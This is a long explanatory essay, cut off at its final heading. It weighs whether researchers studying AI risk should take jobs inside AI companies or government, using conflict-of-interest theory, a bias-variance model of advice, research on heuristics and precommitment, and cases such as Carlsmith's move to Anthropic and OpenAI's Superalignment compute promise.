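# Deciding whether to work inside a government or company when the position may bias your advice

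## What is the decision, and what makes it hard?

Someone who studies the risks of a technology can work outside the organisations that build or regulate it, or take a post inside one. An insider role, meaning one under an institution's authority or pay, gives the researcher access to information, resources and the people who make decisions. It may also change the advice she gives. People in medicine have long argued about this, mostly over drug companies' money, and researchers who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence now argue about it too.

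Suppose a university researcher tests one company's AI model for dangerous behaviour and publishes the results, and the company offers her a job running similar tests. If she accepts, she will see models before release and can report her findings to the people who decide whether to release them. She will also depend on a salary from the company whose models she judges, probably own some of its shares, and need its permission to publish some of her work.

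In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes making this kind of choice. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. He then joined Anthropic, one of the companies developing the most capable AI models, to help specify the character of its model, Claude. He took the job even though he put the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and believed that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thought the job might be the best way for him to help, but said he was not sure.

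### Conflict of interest

Carlsmith's pay gives him a conflict of interest, and the tester's pay would give her one. Under the definition, this isn't an accusation against either of them.

In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adjusted the wording in 2009, and in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a conflict is a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence. This small change is useful because Thompson's "tends to be" leaves some room to argue about whether a particular person's judgement is influenced, whereas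 a risk exists even if no influence occurs.

The tester's primary interest is an accurate account of how dangerous the model is. Her secondary interests include her salary, her shares, promotion and the good opinion of her colleagues. There is nothing wrong with wanting any of these. Rules concentrate on money because people can count it, and the National Academies committee stated that money is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests.

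People with a conflict of interest often say that money would never sway them. This may be true, but nobody else can check it. A research project contains hundreds of small judgements, and examining them all would not reveal the motive behind them. Thompson (2009) points out in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that the researcher may not know the motive either. Asking to be judged on results instead works little better, because most people who rely on the results cannot assess them, and those who can may find an error only after it has done its damage.

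A person can have a conflict of interest without giving distorted advice, meaning advice that differs from what they would have given without the stake. The tester has a conflict of interest from her first day at the company, but she might never give distorted advice.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson rates by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Undue influence becomes more likely as the stake grows relative to normal income in the profession, as the relationship gets longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the work. The tester's conflict is serious by most of these measures. But Thompson also allows that an institution must sometimes accept a conflict to serve the primary interest. For example, the scientist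 who discovered and patented a treatment may have to help design the trial, because a valid trial may need knowledge that only that scientist has. The case for insider roles relies on the same kind of argument.

The legal scholar Marc Rodwin (2018), in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, rejects both definitions. He argues that the term already has a settled meaning in law: a person has a conflict of interest when they have an obligation to serve some party or perform some role, and also have incentives or conflicting loyalties that encourage them to breach it. He objects that looser wording has led later writers to count strong opinions as conflicts, which puts a scientist with a favourite theory in the same class as one who owns shares. If every source of bias is a conflict, everyone has one, and the term no longer helps anyone choose between jobs.

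Rodwin's version also shows that the tester's offer is awkward because an employee owes duties to her employer and cannot treat the company's claim on her as a mere temptation. The National Academies committee calls a clash between two legitimate duties a conflict of obligation and distinguishes it from a conflict of interest. An employee who discovers a danger that her contract forbids her to disclose has both, since her duty of confidentiality conflicts with her duty to warn, and her salary gives her a financial reason to stay silent.

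### The range of positions

Joining outright and staying away are the two ends of a range.

| Position | What the researcher typically gets | What the researcher typically owes |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Unreleased models, computing power, internal information, strong colleagues, a salary and often shares | Confidentiality, work on the company's priorities, sign-off for some publications |
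| Government official | Official standing, a part in policy, sometimes classified information | Loyalty to lawful policy, secrecy, compliance with ethics statutes |
| Appointed adviser | A hearing from officials, some unpublished material | A declaration of interests, discretion about discussions, answers to the questions the agency asks |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Limited access to a system for a set task, usually a fee | Agreed limits on scope, timing and publication |
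| Outside critic | Free choice of subject and freedom to publish, mostly from public information | Nothing to the institution, though funders and readers have expectations |

Contractors and outside evaluators are partial insiders, people who have some of an employee's access without being employees. The seriousness of a conflict of interest doesn't depend only on how much access a person has. By Thompson's criteria, a junior employee who runs fixed procedures under close review may have a milder conflict than an adviser who visits four times a year and decides what counts as safe.

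Outside critics have interests too. Someone who has built a reputation on warnings has something to lose by withdrawing them, and a commenter on Carlsmith's essay observed that people who spend their time among AI pessimists need a plan for the resulting bias, just as company staff need one for theirs. But an outside critic has no duty to the institution and no stake in its revenue.

### Company posts and government posts

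In a company, the stake is largely equity. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of its roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, though leaders hold a disproportionate amount and the typical employee probably has much less. Even a small fraction of that average would be large compared with academic pay.

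Employees also have to wait to own and sell their equity. Shares usually vest, which means an employee owns them only after staying for a set period. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested and so had nothing more to gain from the company's valuation. Few departing employees are in that position. Under the rules that Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes, staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale well in advance. The company intends this to prevent insider trading and let executives speak more openly to staff, so employees get the information partly because they have given up the freedom to sell quickly. People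 can also keep a stake after they leave, since the release schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* covers former employees and consultants as well as current ones.

Companies use contracts to protect commercial secrets, and some have also used them to protect their reputations. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recounts that before May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry.

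A government official's pay does not rise with sales of the product. US law also addresses officials' conflicts of interest directly, through criminal statutes and the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 (both cited by Rodwin). A company researcher's position depends much more on what she and her employer agree. But officials face other pressures. A security clearance gives an official access to classified material and limits what she can say about it, even after she leaves. Officials also serve an elected administration that has a policy and can replace them.

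80,000 Hours warns that employers that value independence, including governments, may hold a company background against an applicant, particularly one who still has a financial stake. This may have happened to Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to run the government's centre for testing AI models, then replaced him while he was still onboarding. A department official told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he was replaced because of his ties to Anthropic, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

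By November the centre had stopped publishing its research. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two anonymous former officials said the centre had also grown closer to the White House, and that staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that someone might alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. A researcher considering a job there would have to weigh both possibilities, since both could be true.

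### How advice becomes distorted

Suppose the tester takes the company job, and two years later she thinks the model is less dangerous than she used to. She may have learned something, since better information is much of the reason to seek access. Her new view is not distorted merely because it suits her employer. It is distorted if it came from her salary or the people around her rather than from the evidence. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against these jobs because they expected newcomers to absorb the views around them for reasons the newcomers would not endorse. The guide adds that colleagues might also persuade them with good arguments. Carlsmith's precautions were to publish his main views before joining and to stay in touch with people who disagree. He declined to promise that he would never move towards his colleagues' opinions, because he saw no strong reason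 yet to mistrust his future conclusions.

She may instead believe exactly what she believed before and say less of it. Carlsmith treats this as a separate danger and negotiated over it in advance. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. On other subjects, AI included, he can publish freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He expects some friction anyway, from informal pressure, from the extra scrutiny that readers give to a company employee, and from simply being busy. Silence can happen inside the building as well, when an employee lets a bad decision pass in a meeting. (Objecting from within and leaving are what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.)

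The job may also change which questions she works on, even if she keeps her beliefs and speaks frankly. Suppose the company asks her to measure how easily users can trick the model into giving dangerous instructions. The work is useful and she reports the results accurately, but outside the company she might have asked whether it should be training a more powerful model at all. Online Ethics Center's *Topics* describes a version of this in laboratory science, where researchers may unconsciously prefer approaches that promise marketable findings to those that would explain a mechanism. This bias is hard to catch because every individual result can be correct. Thompson considers peer review a better check on the results of particular projects than on the direction of research as a whole.

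It matters which of these is happening because each may need a different remedy. A contract that guarantees her right to publish may prevent silence but do nothing if her beliefs have changed. Selling her shares removes one reason for bias, but she keeps the same colleagues and assignments, which may also bias her.

### Two unknown quantities

Whether the tester should accept the job depends heavily on how much good her access would do and how much the job would bias her advice. She cannot measure either beforehand, and she may not be able to afterwards, because each is a difference between what happened and what would have happened if she had declined.

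If the company delays a release after reading her report, her access may deserve the credit, but perhaps its lawyers were already worried or another tester would have found the same fault. The second possibility is the problem of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the work if she had declined. 80,000 Hours considers replaceability usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Confidentiality makes her influence even harder to judge from outside, because a warning that stops a bad plan early may leave no public trace, just like a warning that everybody ignored.

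The distortion is even harder to measure, because nobody sees the advice the same person would have given from outside. Her earlier papers are a poor substitute, because the models have changed and she knows more. Comparing her with researchers who stayed out is not much better. People who accept company jobs probably already thought better of the company, and the company chose them, so insiders as a group could sound more favourable even if none had changed their minds. A simple comparison can't distinguish this selection effect from bias caused by the job.

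Asking an adviser whether her position biases her does not settle the question. In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who holds equity wrote that he does not notice the value of his shares influencing him when he argues internally for commercially costly measures. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing is weak evidence. The employee granted that outsiders had reason to doubt him. He also said that he was surely biased in other ways, by his social surroundings and his stable, high-status job, and that equity contributed a tiny fraction of the total. He may be right about the fraction, but neither he nor the commenter had a way to show it.

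She could not learn enough from an average anyway, because her advice might be sound on a hundred routine questions and biased on the one that matters most. Her record on the routine questions would not show that bias. The company loses little if she reports a minor fault, but it could lose a great deal if she concludes that it should stop. Carlsmith makes this point about equity, noting that a decision such as dropping out of the race to build advanced AI could cost shareholders a lot of money.

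The tester makes these estimates herself, and once the offer arrives, she stands to gain from concluding that access is valuable and that she is hard to corrupt. Carlsmith acknowledged this conflict. He wrote that he gave weight to what the equity could do for his own security and his family, as well as to what he could donate, and that he would accept both the equity and the conflict for now. He plans to reconsider as he learns more about the role, but he will be holding the shares or waiting for them to vest when he does.

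## Why use rules of thumb instead of estimating the consequences?

The tester could still try to estimate the consequences. She would compare how good the company's decisions would be if she advised it from inside or from outside, and choose the better option. She can't fill in the numbers reliably, but writing out the calculation shows how much the answer depends on each one.

### A calculation with invented numbers

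Suppose a manager at the company must judge how dangerous a new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures here are invented. The manager's own estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 12, which means it typically misses by about 12 points in either direction. An outside researcher's estimate is also right on average and has a standard error of 10. An insider sees more, so her standard error is only 6, but her position lowers all her estimates by b points. If b is 5, she rates the danger 5 points too low on average.

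Statisticians often score estimates by their expected squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Any one of the insider's errors is her bias b plus a random part e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². The random part averages zero, so the middle term disappears over many estimates. What remains is the squared bias plus the average of e², which is the variance (the square of the standard error):

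expected squared error = variance + bias²

This gives 144 for the manager, 100 for the outsider and 36 + b² for the insider. The insider is more accurate than the outsider as long as b is below 8, so she can be noticeably biased and still be the better adviser, which is the main argument for insider roles.

Accurate advice does no good if the manager ignores it. Suppose he adopts the outsider's estimate in place of his own 10% of the time, and the insider's 30% of the time. The expected gain from each adviser is the chance that the manager adopts the adviser's estimate times the reduction in squared error when he does.

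| Adviser | Squared error | Reduction from 144 | Chance he listens | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 100 | 44 | 10% | 4.4 |
| Insider, b = 5 | 61 | 83 | 30% | 24.9 |
| Insider, b = 8 | 100 | 44 | 30% | 13.2 |
| Insider, b = 11 | 157 | −13 | 30% | −3.9 |

At b = 8 the two advisers are equally accurate, but the insider does three times as much good because the manager listens to her three times as often. Above that, her advice is less accurate than the outsider's, but her influence means she still does more good until b reaches about 9.7. Once b passes about 10.4 (the square root of 108), her squared error exceeds 144 and the manager would do better with his own estimate. More influence then does more harm, so at b = 11, doubling the chance that he listens to her doubles the expected loss, from 3.9 to 7.8. "They would listen to me" is therefore a good reason to take a job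 only for someone who has grounds for thinking her bias is too small to make her advice worse than the manager's own estimate.

The calculation assumes that the manager follows advice without correcting for bias. If he knew b exactly, he could add it back and the insider would always be the better adviser. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2013) models a committee that knows how biased its adviser is. The adviser understands projects in his own field better than the committee does, but also benefits personally when the committee funds them, so he recommends some that fall a little short of its standard. If his bias is small, the committee still follows his advice, because his information is worth the occasional bad project. Above a certain level of bias, the committee learns nothing from his recommendations and funds no projects in his field. A decision-maker who can see the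 bias can therefore limit the damage by ignoring the advice, so large losses are more likely when nobody, including the adviser, can see it.

Other simplifications probably favor the insider. The manager may listen 30% of the time on average but hardly ever when the insider says the company should stop. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but underestimating a serious danger may do far more harm than overestimating it. On the other hand, the calculation treats the outsider as unbiased, when real outsiders have reputations and funders that may bias them.

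### Many advisers with the same bias

Researchers other than the tester have offers too. Suppose the manager averages the estimates of n advisers whose random errors are independent. Those errors partly cancel, so the average has one nth of the variance of a single estimate, but a bias b that all the advisers share remains. The expected squared error is then 100/n for outsiders and 36/n + b² for insiders, so the insiders do better only if b is below 8/√n.

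A single insider has a lower error than a single outsider as long as her bias is below 8. With four advisers on each side the limit is 4, with 16 it is 2, and with 100 it is 0.8. At b = 5, one insider has a lower error than one outsider (61 against 100), but four insiders have a higher error than four outsiders (34 against 25). Hiring more insiders with the same bias cannot bring the error below 25. Insiders therefore need to be less biased in a field where most experts hold insider roles than in one where only a few do.

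A mix of insiders and outsiders can do better than either group alone. If four advisers are weighted equally and b is still 5, four outsiders have a squared error of 25. Replacing one of them with an insider lowers it to about 22.6, because the group gains her information and dilutes her bias. A second insider raises the error slightly, to 23.3, a third raises it to 27.1, and a fourth to 34. So a job that is worth taking for the first researcher can be harmful for the fourth to take, even with the same access and bias.

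These results assume that the outsiders make independent mistakes, which might not be true. They read the same public papers and may all miss whatever the company hasn't published. If a quarter of their squared error came from a mistake they all shared, a very large group of outsiders would do no better than a very large group of insiders with b = 5. The insiders' biases might also differ. Employees of rival companies may each favour their own employer's methods, and averaging would cancel some of that. But averaging would not cancel a bias that all the companies share, such as a belief that suits the whole industry (for example, that its products are safe) or the optimism that would result if every company hired people who were already optimistic.

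### What a rule offers

A rule of thumb is a decision rule that uses a few inputs and deliberately ignores others, such as declining any post that forbids public criticism of the employer. It is attractive because someone who follows it doesn't have to estimate the adviser's bias, b. A change of six points in b, on a scale of 100, turned an expected gain of 24.9 into a loss, and nobody knows how to measure bias that finely.

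The person who estimates the bias, b, may also profit from a low figure. If the tester's true bias would be 11 and she puts it at 5, she will forecast a gain of 24.9 but cause a loss of 3.9, and she won't find the error by checking her arithmetic. How often people make such mistakes in their own favour is a question for the experiments on self-serving judgement. A simple rule gives her fewer figures to adjust. She may still be tempted to break it, but she or a friend would probably notice if she did.

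A rule can also account for the other people who face the same choice. Suppose four researchers each compare themselves with a single outsider, find that a squared error of 61 is better than 100, and join. Together they have raised the group's squared error from 25 to 34, though none of them made an arithmetic mistake. To avoid this, each would have to know how many others had joined or were about to. A shared rule could keep some of them outside, but only if enough people in the field followed it. If the company fills the post anyway with someone more biased, the tester's refusal may have made the advice it gets worse.

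### When ignoring information improves a prediction

A rule of thumb may work better than a careful estimate even when a careful estimate is possible. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that people can sometimes predict more accurately by ignoring information, even when the information is free and they have unlimited time to think about it.

Their explanation uses nearly the same sum as the adviser calculation. A prediction method's total error is its squared bias, plus its variance, plus noise that no method can remove. Bias here is the gap between the truth and the method's average conclusion over many samples, and has nothing to do with money. Variance is how much the method's conclusions change from one sample to another.

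Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with a year of daily temperatures in London. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to samples of 30 observations. Higher-degree curves matched the sample better, but predictions of new observations improved only up to degree 4, a fairly simple curve, and then got worse because the more flexible curves also followed random variation in the sample. In an artificial example where the true curve was of degree 3, a curve of degree 2 was too simple to be right but still predicted better than one of degree 10. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) makes the same point about regression: leaving out a factor that matters can improve predictions if estimating its effect would add more variance than omitting it adds bias.

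They also report tests on practical problems. One method, take-the-best, guesses which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It goes through the clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that favours either city. Across 20 data sets, it used an average of 2.4 clues, while multiple regression used 7.7. Regression fit the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better. In another comparison they describe, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 sophisticated methods of choosing investments against dividing the money equally. None of the sophisticated methods consistently earned better returns, even with ten years of data to learn from.

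Gigerenzer and Brighton expect simple methods to do best when observations are few and noisy, as they are for someone deciding whether to take an insider role. She will make this choice perhaps two or three times in her life, see the results late, and never learn what would have happened otherwise. If she builds a detailed forecast from stories about five former colleagues, she might well have reached the opposite conclusion from stories about five others.

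But Gigerenzer and Brighton's results do not show that any particular rule about jobs works. Take-the-best ranks its clues by how well each predicted past cases with known answers, and nobody has a scored list of past decisions to join companies. Simple methods can also fail. In an artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a more elaborate version of itself. Their formula can also favour joining, because an insider with a moderate bias and a small variance is a better adviser than an unbiased outsider with a large variance, so someone who uses it to defend simple rules cannot dismiss every biased adviser.

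Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, dispute the idea that ignoring information is ever best. They proved that take-the-best, and a related method that counts all clues equally, give the same answers as a Bayesian reasoner whose initial beliefs on certain points are so strong that no data could change them. They then varied the strength of those beliefs and tested the results on 20 data sets previously used to compare simple and complex methods. In every data set, the best predictions came from beliefs of medium strength, which gave the extra information less weight but did not ignore it. In their reanalysis of house prices, take-the-best did better than ordinary regression when each had 20 cases to learn from, but worse when each had 100. The wider dispute is still open. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) calls the relationship between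 research on simple heuristics and Bayesian accounts of thought awkward, and proposes that the two describe the same computation under some conditions.

If Parpart and colleagues are right, the tester should start from a rule and adjust somewhat when she has strong evidence about this particular job. That is good advice for an impartial estimator, but she has to decide how strongly to believe in the rule at the start, and she has no data set on which to test different strengths. If she wants the job, she can decide that she never believed in the rule very strongly. An absolute rule wastes information, but she doesn't have to choose how much weight to give it. So their result weakens the claim that ignoring information makes people more accurate, but not the argument that rules guard against self-interest.

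### Deciding before the offer arrives

The tester can set a rule before she has a job offer, when she has less to gain from a lenient rule. This is a form of precommitment, a choice made in advance that limits what someone can later decide under pressure.

*Constructed Criteria* reports three studies that suggest why it matters when people choose their criteria. Participants considered male and female applicants for jobs that people associate with one sex. They decided that the job required whatever qualifications the applicant of the preferred sex had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed themselves to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. Someone who wants a job could similarly adjust her criteria to fit its terms. If it offers excellent access but restricts publication, she may conclude that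 access matters more, though she might have concluded the reverse about a job with the opposite terms. This is only an analogy, because the participants were choosing among other people and had no salary at stake.

Writing the criteria down does not help much if she overrides them whenever a case looks special. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw each applicant's rating of green, yellow or red, but could hire whomever they preferred. Those who overruled the ratings more often hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings of the applicants each manager had to choose from. In the firms that recorded output, the study found no sign that these recruits produced more while they stayed. These managers should have hired better people if they overruled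 the test only when they knew something it had missed.

The study covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires after testing began, but it was not an experiment. Its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned him down would appear to have overruled the test. More importantly, the firm behind the test built it from records of how earlier workers performed, while the tester's rule about insider roles is not based on any such record. The managers' mistakes show that people often make bad exceptions to a good rule, but they give her no reason to trust an untested rule.

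Precommitment also has a drawback, because she may later learn something that ought to change her mind. She can reduce this drawback by writing down in advance what would justify an exception, such as a contractual right to publish her results without approval. If she thinks of the exception only after reading the offer, she is again relying on judgment that the offer may have biased.

### Rule worship and the differences between roles

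The best-known objection to following rules in this way comes from the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who held that an action is right or wrong because of its own consequences. *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1956) treats moral rules only as useful shortcuts. Smart imagines a rule that gives the best result in 99% of cases, and someone who has worked out that her case is an exception. If she has perfect faith in the impartiality of her calculation but still obeys the rule, allowing misery she could have prevented, Smart calls this "superstitious rule-worship".

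He compares her to a sailor who finds his position from the tables in an almanac. Suppose the tables were right 99% of the time, and a long calculation from the stars were always right. A sailor without time for the calculation would be sensible to use the tables. But if he did the calculation and found that the tables were wrong, it would be absurd to steer by them anyway.

Smart makes an exception that fits the tester's position quite closely. He describes an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. This man is more likely to reach the right answer if he trusts ordinary morality instead of calculating. Likewise, a sailor who often makes arithmetic mistakes may be right to stick with the almanac. So a researcher who follows a rule because she distrusts her own estimate of b is not guilty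 of rule worship, even by Smart's standards.

His objection does apply to someone who keeps the rule after the reason for it has gone. Suppose three well-informed people with nothing to gain examine the tester's offer and agree that her bias would be small and her influence large. Her self-interest is then no longer much of a reason to refuse. She might still refuse because too many others have joined, but she can check, at least roughly, how many have.

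Smart also thought that calculating consequences was more useful in public affairs than in private life, and gave the hydrogen bomb as an example of the greater danger in public affairs. A decision about a job at an AI company involves both, because the public faces the danger and the person deciding has a salary at stake. The size of the danger gives her a strong reason to get the answer right, but it doesn't make her estimate more impartial.

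A rule for all insider roles also has to cover very different jobs. Suppose each role has either b = 5 or b = 11, with the influence assumed earlier and one adviser at a time. A researcher who refuses a role of the better kind gives up a gain of 20.5 (24.9 less the 4.4 she would achieve outside), while one who refuses a role of the worse kind avoids a loss of 8.3. Refusing every role is therefore better than accepting every role only if more than about 71% are of the worse kind. Even if 80% were, a researcher who accepted every good role would do better by judging case by case than by refusing every role, provided she recognised at least about 38% of the bad ones. That standard is not demanding, though someone who badly wants the job could fail to meet it.

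The result changes if the bad roles are more harmful. If b is 16 instead of 11, the expected harm from each bad role is 44.4, and refusing every role beats accepting every role once about 30% of roles are bad. So a rule of refusing every role looks better to people who expect a few insiders to do great damage than to people who expect most biased advice to be slightly off.

In one real case from medical research, a blanket rule would probably have done harm. Li studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of working scientists score their colleagues' proposals. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers at the same meeting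 but different numbers of close permanent members. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a substantial improvement in the proposal's quality would have.

Some of that was favouritism, but Li found that close reviewers were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. She could compare later citations for funded and rejected proposals because many rejected applicants published the work anyway. She estimated that treating applicants close to a reviewer like any others would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously describes the advantage of expertise over bias as weak. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li explains that reviewers' information is hard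 to separate from their biases because both come from working in the same field.

Her result counts against a rule that excludes everyone with an interest in the answer, but it is weaker evidence about company jobs. The reviewers preferred their own kind of science, while a company employee's salary and shares depend on the product they are judging. The reviewers also sat on committees with dozens of members from different specialities, so their preferences could partly offset one another. A company's safety staff all have the same employer, and adding more of them won't remove any bias they share.

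## What is access worth?

In her calculation, the tester assumed that she would make smaller errors inside the company because she would see more, and that the manager would listen to her more often. There is some evidence on both points, most of it indirect. Working inside can also give her resources, such as computing power for experiments, and credibility that she keeps after leaving.

### Information

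In May 2026, Buck and Anders tried to estimate the value of the information alone in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Buck, whose opinions the post gives, compares a job at a leading AI company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He asks how large n would have to be for him to value the two equally, if all he wanted was to learn things that help AI go well. His answer is about 2.5 months.

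This is one person's guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. The median view among the company employees he asked was similar, but he would like someone to run a proper survey. He is also unusually well connected. He talks to company researchers all the time, hears the rumours, and occasionally someone tells him what seems to be an important secret. A university researcher who relies on published papers starts out knowing less, so would presumably gain more than 2.5 months by joining.

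Buck based his figure on three areas of knowledge. He thinks the most important is safety work and how companies approach it. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains its models to behave, what goes wrong, and what the company does about it. For example, outsiders know very little about how companies train a model's character, the work Carlsmith joined Anthropic to do. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to signs of danger. Some employees Buck knows changed their views on the risk moderately after learning such private information, while others told him it made little difference.

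The second area is what new models can do. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage of training, about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. But Buck thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them, which gives employees less of a head start. Employees also don't always understand what they have. The public reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised the people who built it.

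Buck considers technical advances in algorithms and model design the least important area. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and knowing them would have helped an outsider predict progress. But he thinks most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on such details, and anyone can study the models that some companies release for download.

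This advantage varies over time, which a single figure doesn't show. In most months the tester might learn little that outsiders won't hear soon anyway, but an employee who knew about o1 early had most of a year to prepare for it. Nobody knows how to convert months of foresight into points in the tester's calculation, but the result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If her extra information cuts her standard error from 10 to 9, instead of to 6, she is more accurate than the outsider only while her bias is below about 4.4 points. With a standard error of 6, her bias could be almost 8 points and she would still be more accurate.

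### Has the gap widened?

Buck expected the employees' advantage to shrink at first and perhaps grow much larger later. If a company's own AI systems sped up its research and put it well ahead, it would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for internal use. Outsiders might also hear less gossip. A two-month lead in information would matter more when the technology was changing faster, because an outsider's work could be out of date before she finished it.

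Companies have since held back some of their work for safety reasons, which could have a similar effect, depending on what they hold back. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August. Such a pause delays what both employees and outsiders learn about the next model. The gap between what the two groups know widens when a company finishes a model and uses it internally without releasing it. OpenAI does have unreleased models, since it agreed in November to show some of them to outside assessors. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this agreement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

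A company can also withhold a model without hiding what it can do. When Buck wrote, Anthropic had no plans to release its Mythos model, but it had published the model's test results a month after staff began using it. Someone who only needed to know roughly how capable Mythos was lost about a month, while someone who needed to run experiments on it could not start at all. So withheld models have probably widened the gap more for experimenters like the tester than for people who advise on policy. These cases don't show whether the typical delay has grown since the summer, but a second estimate by the same method would help answer that.

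Some of the information may reach governments first. A California law, SB-53, requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. An official who reads those reports could know things that outside critics and employees of rival companies don't.

### Resources

Some experiments are very hard to do outside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives as examples work that needs reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. Being an employee doesn't guarantee either. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

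The best-known promise of resources to safety researchers went badly. In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work, over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said then that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Less than a year later, both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

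Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the company's leaders routinely turned down this team's requests. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike, however, said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. This supports the account of a shortage but doesn't confirm how far OpenAI fell short of its promise.

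The promise was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little in its first year and still claimed to be on schedule. The announcement also said OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, so the company could arguably have counted their computing power too.

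Even so, the team's members might not have had more computing power elsewhere. They did publish some work, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Kahn gives no figure for the computing power they received, and it may still have been far more than a university could offer. A researcher with an offer should compare the resources she would have outside with those she is likely to get inside, and the size of the promise is a poor guide to what she will get.

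Constantin reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That computing power goes to watching the company's systems, and safety researchers can't use it for experiments of their own choosing. So it doesn't fulfil OpenAI's 2023 promise, even though that figure was also 20%.

Irving came to think he had overvalued company resources. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he would want to do fitted better inside an AI company, and that he was setting it aside to advise on policy. After two years at AISI he called this "a bad take". He argues that company researchers concentrate on the work companies are best placed to do, then come to see it as the important work. He also blames some groupthink. Irving is recruiting for AISI and starting a nonprofit to do independent research, so he has reasons to favour this conclusion. But he has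 worked on both sides, and he still says some research goes most smoothly inside a company. The value of a company's resources therefore depends on the project, and a researcher whose best idea needs only public models gives up little by staying out.

### Contacts and influence

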